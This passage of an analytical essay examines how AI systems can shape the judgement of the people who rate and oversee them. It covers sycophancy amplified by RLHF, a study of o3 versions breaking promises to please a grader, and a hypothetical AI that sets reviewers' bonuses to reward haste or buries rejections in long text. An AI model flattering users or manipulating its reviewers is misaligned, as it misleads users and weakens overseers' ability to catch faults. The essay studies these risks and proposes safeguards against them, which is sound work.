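A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to this behaviour, along with other changes. Before the launch, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI followed the users' judgment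 and launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The users' approval was less informative than it seemed, because it may have been a response to the flattery.

People seem to like sycophantic AI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, in which participants rated sycophantic responses as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The same study found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did.

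#### How training enlarges a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can turn a modest preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which responses raters prefer, and then scores the chatbot's responses. In the idealised version, training multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The response's score is r, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

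Suppose a chatbot initially agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. If agreeing scores 1 point more than correcting, the chatbot will agree about 40% of the time when β is 1 and 65% when β is 2. The difference comes from stronger training pressure, since the raters' preferences are the same in both cases. If correcting scores 1 point more, agreement will fall to about 8% when β is 1.

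The researchers tested public reward models on questions where the user pushed for a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than responses that corrected the user. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

Human raters may still be a smaller part of the problem than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable response more often, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often when the user was right. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' result, because they tested only cases where the user was wrong. The preference for agreement also depends on who does the rating.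 When users made invalid moral claims, raters in one dataset favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly favoured disagreement.

Information about the user had a larger effect. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, 14 models agreed inappropriately 7 percentage points more often on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic, but the result is relevant to oversight because a company's AI may hold real records about the staff who review it.

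Most of this evidence concerns preferences people already have. None of these studies appears to have measured whether an AI gradually lowers a rater's standards, as in the customer example.

#### Learning to follow the grader

A model could also learn to seek approval itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

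| Share of attempts that broke the promise | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also tended to side with the grader more often on trivial matters of style, though the strength of the trend varied by task. Models with safety training may behave differently.

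This experiment used a fixed grader, so the model could not change what was rewarded. None of the experiments on language models tested an AI that sets its overseers' pay. Training can favour behaviour that wins approval, but no one has shown what a system would learn if approval also depended on a bonus scheme it had designed.

### The overseers' own incentives

Suppose a company employs people to check an AI's work before using it. For the table, suppose also that 10 of every 100 items are faulty and that reviewers always approve the sound ones.

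| | Careful review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Faults caught | 90% | 30% |
| Points per hour, at one point per review | 3 | 12 |
| Faults missed per 100 items | 1 | 7 |
| Items approved per 100 | 91 | 97 |

Suppose an AI sets the bonus scheme for the people who review its work, and its own reward depends on how much of that work they approve. If it gives reviewers one point per review, those who rush earn four times as many points as those who are careful. The AI's approval rate then rises from 91% to 97%, although its work is no better. Every review is genuine, and the only change in the company's records is that reviewers complete four times as many reviews. A human manager might choose the same scheme to clear a backlog, so the scheme alone would not reveal that anything was wrong.

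Paying reviewers for each fault they find doesn't solve the problem. A careful reviewer finds 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 faults an hour and a quick one finds 12 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.36, so the quick reviewer still earns more as long as there is more work waiting.

The scheme could instead award one point per review and deduct P points for each missed fault. A careful reviewer would then earn 3 − 0.03P points an hour and a quick one 12 − 0.84P, so the careful reviewer would earn more once P exceeded about 11. But the scheme can only penalize missed faults that someone later discovers. If only one in ten is discovered, the penalty has to exceed 111 points, which is more than a careful reviewer earns in 37 hours before deductions. Careful reviewers miss some faults too, so few people would accept such terms. A fixed hourly wage would remove the reason to hurry, but it would not reward care.

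Research on paying annotators, the people who rate or label data for AI companies, addresses part of this problem. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies a bonus for annotators who do well enough on questions the company uses to check them. The theory suggests that these questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary ones. In experiments, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than standard survey checks did. But because annotators adapt to the test, adding questions improves the test much more slowly than ordinary statistics would predict.

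Comparing annotators with experts works poorly for matters of preference because annotators differ from one another. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes checking whether each annotator's own judgements are consistent, and basing a bonus on the result.

Both methods should help catch carelessness. But a company can write golden questions only where someone knows the answer, and it may need its reviewers most where nobody does. And a reviewer who always prefers flattery would pass a consistency test. In both studies, the company designs the contract and wants accurate judgements, so neither covers what happens when the designer benefits from inaccurate ones.

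### Giving no credit for influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes changing what counts towards an AI's reward. The designer marks part of the world, such as a person's preferences, as "delicate" and draws a diagram of what affects what. The AI then evaluates each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action. In symbols, it maximises U(a, Z(ā)) instead of U(a, Z(a)), where U is the total reward, a is the action, ā is the default action and Z is the delicate part.

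For the assistant and its customer, this means predicting the rating she would have given if her standards had not changed. Improving the answer still adds 1, but making her easier to please adds nothing.

The method does not require the AI to keep the delicate part fixed. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The modified agent takes the long way round, but it will use the short path if the person ends up in the river by accident.

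This is safe only if accidental influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues. The method slowed the change in readers' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, because readers still grew fonder of whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

The designer also needs an accurate diagram, some way to observe people's beliefs, and an ethical view about what is delicate. The designer could easily leave something out. If the designer of the reviewed AI marked the reviewers' opinions as delicate but forgot their bonus scheme, the AI would still get full credit for approvals it gained by making the reviewers hurry.

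### Fixed outside judges

A simpler remedy is to use a judge that the AI cannot influence, such as an outside panel or a model of raters' preferences that the developers freeze before training. Like the path-specific objective, a frozen model would not reward the assistant for making its customer easier to please.

But a fixed judge keeps its faults. It can keep applying views that people have abandoned for good reasons, as with Carroll and colleagues' initial-reward objective. If it slightly favours agreement, training will amplify that bias. Updating the judge can correct old mistakes, but new ratings from people the AI has already influenced will reintroduce that influence.

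Replacing human judges with an AI does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some instructions favoured agreement, and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then used an AI judge to train a small model, emphasising each of 20 values in one run and suppressing it in another. The models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average when the judge emphasised the value, and 36.9% when it suppressed it. The difference was small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one, but emphasis led to more inappropriate agreement than suppression for all 20 values.

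### Separating the roles

A company can also bar the AI it is evaluating from decisions about its evaluators' pay, workload and targets. In the review example, someone whose income does not depend on approvals would set the bonus. This blocks the AI's most direct way of influencing its evaluators without requiring anyone to model how people's preferences change.

Shapira and colleagues suggest a similar separation for ratings. They conjecture that chatbots would become less sycophantic if someone other than the person asking a question rated the answers, because people may favour answers that match their own beliefs. They did not test this. A separate rater might share the asker's misconception, and would know less about what the asker needed.

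Even when the AI has no formal say in the reviewers' bonus, the person who sets it may rely on the AI's reports about the backlog, or work for a company that earns more when reviews are quick. The bonus could then still reward haste.

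## Requirements for an AI that sets incentives

No EU law appears to forbid a company from letting an AI propose bonuses for the people who review its work. The closest rules are in the EU's AI Act, which bans several uses of AI. A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the AI Act bans

The ban on harmful manipulation applies only if an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a choice they would not otherwise have made. That choice must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

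An AI can violate the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation without anyone intending it to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of an AI that learns manipulative techniques because they earn better ratings in training. The ban can also cover techniques that people notice but cannot resist. It might also protect the people who oversee an AI, since the Commission's examples include an AI that behaves well only while someone is evaluating it.

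The condition of significant harm leaves many systems outside the ban. In another of the Commission's examples, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The ban doesn't cover it because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The chatbot would probably still fail Sunstein's test for ethical nudging because it undermines autonomy. The hidden reward schedules of the choice-engineering competition would probably fall outside the ban too, because they cost each participant only a few cents.

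The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies even when the technique is not hidden, so it can cover a points system that everyone can see. It protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Examples include a toy that gives children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky climbs, and a game that works out a personalised, unpredictable schedule of rewards to keep a child playing. Debt can count as a vulnerability, but loneliness does not. The ban might therefore cover a platform that offered drivers less pay because they were in debt, if the harm was significant.

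The ban on social scoring applies when a system evaluates people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to worse treatment that is in an unrelated part of life, unjustified, or out of proportion to what they did. Rewards can also count, because rewarding some people means treating others less favourably. A landlord who set rents using tenants' fitness-app scores would probably break the ban. An employer that scores reviewers on their reviewing probably would not, since the Commission accepts lawful employee evaluations for a specific purpose.

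It is uncertain how courts will apply any of this. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. A year after the bans took effect in February 2025, no authority had announced any enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added bans concerning child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent, neither of which relates to incentives.

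### Consumer law and platform work

Consumer law sets a lower threshold than significant harm. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, it is enough that a misleading or aggressive practice would be likely to change an average consumer's decision about a transaction. The Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate users through their interfaces, but Słotwiński (2026), in *Algorithmic choice architecture reinforced by influencer messaging*, points out that this rule does not apply where consumer or data protection law already does. He considers continuously adapting nudges much harder to assess under consumer law than a fixed trick in an interface.

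The proposed Digital Fairness Act could go further. Its targets include addictive design, manipulative interfaces and profiling that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, according to Goodwin's *Background* (2025). A rule on addictive design might cover streaks and weekly leagues even if the app were honest about them. The responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, promised a proposal before the end of 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act is not yet law.

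The EU Platform Work Directive deals with incentives most directly. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers automated systems that set the price of a job, hand out work or restrict accounts, whether or not they deceive anyone. Platforms must tell workers what kinds of decisions these systems make and the main factors they use. Workers can ask a person to explain a decision and to review it, and only a person may decide to close an account. Platforms must not use these systems to put undue pressure on workers.

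The Directive also entitles people to a copy of their ratings, though it doesn't require other platforms to take them into account. It covers online work, so it could protect someone who checks an AI's answers through a data-labelling platform, but it would not protect someone employed by an ordinary company to do the same job.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers also write rules for their own models. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks its Claude models to influence people by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to appeal to self-interest only where this is accurate and relevant. Under this rule, Claude could truthfully tell a student how much a finished chapter would help her, but it could not invent a prize. Anthropic also warns against paternalism and against encouraging people to use Claude in ways they would not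 endorse on reflection, and it gives high priority to Claude not undermining human oversight.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the company's models from steering users towards the model's own agenda. They must not adopt OpenAI's revenue or their own survival as goals. If a request seems to conflict with the user's longer-term aims, the model should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision.

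Both documents mainly address deception, manipulation and unhealthy reliance, and neither has a specific rule on points, streaks or staff bonuses. A model asked to design a bonus for its own reviewers would have to recognise for itself that paying for speed could weaken oversight.

### Seven requirements

Existing rules therefore don't restrict most openly displayed incentives unless they seriously harm someone or concern platform workers. The seven requirements below would fill much of that gap. They are a synthesis, not an existing standard. The first five adapt other people's proposals, and the last two have precedents in other fields but no known equivalent for AI incentives. The tests are new unless credited.

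#### 1. The goal is the person's own

The best-known version of this requirement is Thaler and Sunstein's, that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Self++* proposes a stricter version that requires every nudge to serve a goal the user has stated.

An auditor could pick incentives at random from an app's records and check that each one served a goal the user had stated in their own words before the app set the incentive. The auditor could also ask the user to rank five of their tasks without seeing the points, then compare that ranking with the app's. This would help catch distortions caused by input forms, such as the 1% minimum that may have inflated small goals in the goal-suggestion experiment.

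The test would miss someone who has come to value the score itself. After a year of step counts, she may sincerely enter "more steps" as next year's goal, and the record will show no problem.

#### 2. The incentives do not change which action is best by that goal

Collecting as many points as possible must still serve the original goal. Ng, Harada and Russell set this condition for machines, and Lieder and Griffiths applied it to people. Points that follow Ng, Harada and Russell's formula meet the condition automatically, as long as the model is right. For any other scheme, a tester can train a program to maximize points and check whether its behavior still serves the goal.

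The tutor that gives one point per exercise would fail, because the program would do only easy exercises. The tutor would pass if hard exercises earned enough extra points.

The program can only try actions that the model contains. Suppose the best thing a student could do this evening is call her sister, who has had bad news. A to-do app that counts the call as slacking off will deduct points for it, and the test will not reveal the mistake.

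#### 3. The person can see, contest and leave the scheme

The Platform Work Directive covers much of the first two requirements. *Self++* would let users weaken or switch off any nudge. The European Commission also encourages transparency and user control as ways to avoid breaching the manipulation ban.

An auditor could test whether people understand the scheme by asking a sample of users which of two actions earns more, what the operator gains, and what they would lose by leaving. More than 90% of the smokers in the Philippine trial could describe the main terms of their contract, so a pass mark of 90% is realistic. Testers could also plant errors in their own accounts, complain, and count how many the operator corrects. They could then compare how long it takes to leave with how long it takes to join.

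Someone may be unable to resist an incentive even if they fully understand it and can opt out in two taps. In the advance-directive experiment, the default swayed even people who knew about it.

#### 4. Success is measured outside the score and against a comparison group

An operator would choose in advance an outcome that earns no points, withhold the incentive from a random group, and publish the difference in that outcome between this group and the people who received the incentive. Trials of learned messages already make random comparisons, and the planned ADAPT system would do so in daily use by keeping some randomness in every decision.

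A trial needs large groups to detect a small effect. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If daily steps have a standard deviation of 3,000 and the incentive adds 200, each group needs 16 × 15² = 3,600 people. A small company could rarely recruit that many people alone, so it would have to rely on a larger trial of a similar scheme or admit that it doesn't know whether its own scheme works.

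An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If 98 of 100 users gain 300 steps and the other two exercise until they injure themselves, the average gain is still large. The chatbot that learned to encourage harmful plans did so with only 2% of its simulated users.

#### 5. The AI gains nothing from changing its judges

Farquhar et al. proposed the most direct approach, which gives an AI no credit for results it gets by changing people. Carroll et al. and Krueger et al. studied similar approaches.

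A company can test how much of a rise in an AI's ratings comes from better answers by using judges the AI has never influenced. Suppose customers' average rating of an assistant rises from 6 to 8 in a year. The company mixes old and new answers, without dates, and shows them to people who have never used the assistant. If these people rate the old answers 6 and the new ones 6.5, better answers explain only about half a point of the rise. The other 1.5 points could come from the assistant's influence, or from something harmless such as customers learning to ask better questions.

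The developers could also train a copy of the assistant with a simulated judge whose standards it can lower, and see whether it learns to lower them. But an assistant could pass that test and still change its users if the company tried several versions and kept the one with the highest ratings.

#### 6. The AI does not set its overseers' incentives without independent approval

Accounting offers a precedent. In the United States, a listed company's audit committee is responsible for hiring and paying its outside auditor, so that managers do not control the pay of the people who check their accounts. Shapira and colleagues suggest a similar separation for chatbots, in which someone other than the asker rates the answers.

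To check compliance, an auditor would list everyone whose judgement is used to train, evaluate or approve the AI, and everyone who could stop it. The auditor would then find out who set each person's pay, targets and workload, and what the AI contributed to those decisions. Whoever decides whether to approve an incentive scheme should earn the same either way, and should have figures that did not come from the AI.

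A requirement that covers only formal incentives, such as pay, would miss informal ones. Suppose an AI responds to each approval of its work with one line and to each rejection with ten pages that the reviewer has to read. Rejecting the work then takes her an extra half hour, so she has an incentive to approve it even though her pay hasn't changed.

#### 7. Schemes expire unless renewed

Legislatures sometimes give a law an end date, so it lapses unless they vote to keep it. The Platform Work Directive is weaker, because it requires platforms to evaluate their systems at least every two years but lets the systems keep running in the meantime.

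The simplest test is to let the end date pass and see whether the incentives stop automatically. Renewal should require an active choice, since many people would leave a pre-ticked box as it is. It should also follow a week or two without the incentive, so that people can see how they behave when it is gone.

An end date gives little protection against a scheme that works fast. RaCaS needed only 100 choices to steer people, so it would have finished long before any realistic deadline.

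### A to-do coach and a bonus scheme

The requirements give very different results for the student's to-do coach and a company AI that proposes bonuses for staff who review its work. In the table, the company AI proposes one point per review, and its own reward rises with approvals.

| Requirement | To-do coach | Company AI |
|---|---|---|
| Own goal | Met, since she enters her goals and their values | Not met, since the employer sets the goal |
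| Best action unchanged | Met if her values and time estimates are right | Not met, because rushing earns more |
| See, contest and leave | Easy to meet | Leaving means resigning |
| Outside measure and comparison | Difficult with one user | Easy with planted faults |
| No gain from changing judges | Not met if her ratings train the app | Not met |
| Independent approval | Not met if she is also an overseer | Not met unless someone independent approves |
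| Expiry | Easy, for example when she submits her thesis | Easy, for example after three months |

#### The coach

The main problem with the coach is the student's evening rating. If the developers train the next version on it, she becomes an overseer, and the sixth requirement, read literally, would forbid the app from giving her points without outside approval. The developers can avoid this by using her ratings only to adjust her own settings. They could train the app on other evidence, such as whether people finished the goals they had entered.

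Measuring success is harder. The app could switch the points off in ten randomly chosen weeks out of twenty, and her supervisor could judge each week's progress without knowing which weeks had points. By the rule of thumb above, ten weeks of each kind would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. To detect smaller differences, the developers would need to combine results from many students, which would tell them more about the average student than about her.

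#### The bonus scheme

An employer can reasonably set the goal of a job, so the first requirement needs to be weaker here. The reviewers should know and accept the goal, which might be to find faults before customers do. The proposed bonus works against that goal because it rewards haste.

The company could discover this by planting 20 faults in the work each reviewer checks. A careful reviewer would find about 18 and a quick one about 6. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large, so one round would be enough to show that the bonus was doing damage. The AI must not choose the planted faults or know where they are.

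Changing the AI's own reward is harder. If the company rewarded the AI for work in which nobody later found a fault, the AI would gain from making faults hard to find. It would be better to base the reward on an outside team's close examination of a random sample of the work, provided the AI has no influence over the team's pay.

Independent approval would help, but the approver would still start from the AI's draft, which can act like a default. It would be safer to bar the AI from proposing bonuses for its own reviewers. The company would lose little, because managers and reviewers can draft the scheme themselves. Using a second copy of the same model would not solve the problem if both copies gain from easy approval.

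### Where the requirements conflict

Full disclosure makes some schemes easier to game. Reviewers who knew which faults were planted would find those and rush everything else. The company can still disclose that it plants faults, how many, and the penalty for missing one, while keeping their locations secret until the reviews are done. This secrecy conflicts with the right to contest, because a reviewer who disputes a planted fault has to see it and may describe it to colleagues. The company would then have to replace that item, but the extra work is reasonable because it gives the reviewer a fair hearing. The to-do coach has no such conflict, since its points work only if the student can see them.

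An expiry date can change which action is best. In the example of the student's morning, writing a draft earned 3 points and revising it lost 8. If the scheme expires between the two steps, she keeps the 3 points and avoids the loss. If she plans ahead, she will write the draft, wait for the scheme to end, and then revise. Her own rewards and points would then total 8, compared with 0 if she finished before the scheme ended, so she would learn to delay. The app could prevent this by deducting the 8 points on the last day, but she would see that as a penalty for having written a draft. It would be kinder to end the scheme only when she has finished or dropped a goal.

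Using a comparison group means withholding help from people who asked for it, but the loss can be small. If a daily suggestion adds 300 steps and the app skips one suggestion in ten at random, each person loses an average of 30 steps a day. Most users would probably accept that if the operator told them beforehand. Withholding a medication reminder from someone who might miss a dose would be harder to justify.

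The freedom to leave also conflicts with commitment contracts, where a notice period is the best compromise.

Finally, the safest standard for judging the AI is one it has never influenced, but a person's goals should be able to change as she learns. If the coach kept to the goals she entered in her first week, it could not influence the standard, but it might push her to finish a chapter she had good reason to abandon. If it accepted every change at once, it could gain from persuading her to want something easier. A partial solution is to let her rewrite her goals during the break before renewal, after two weeks without points, when the score probably has the least hold on her.
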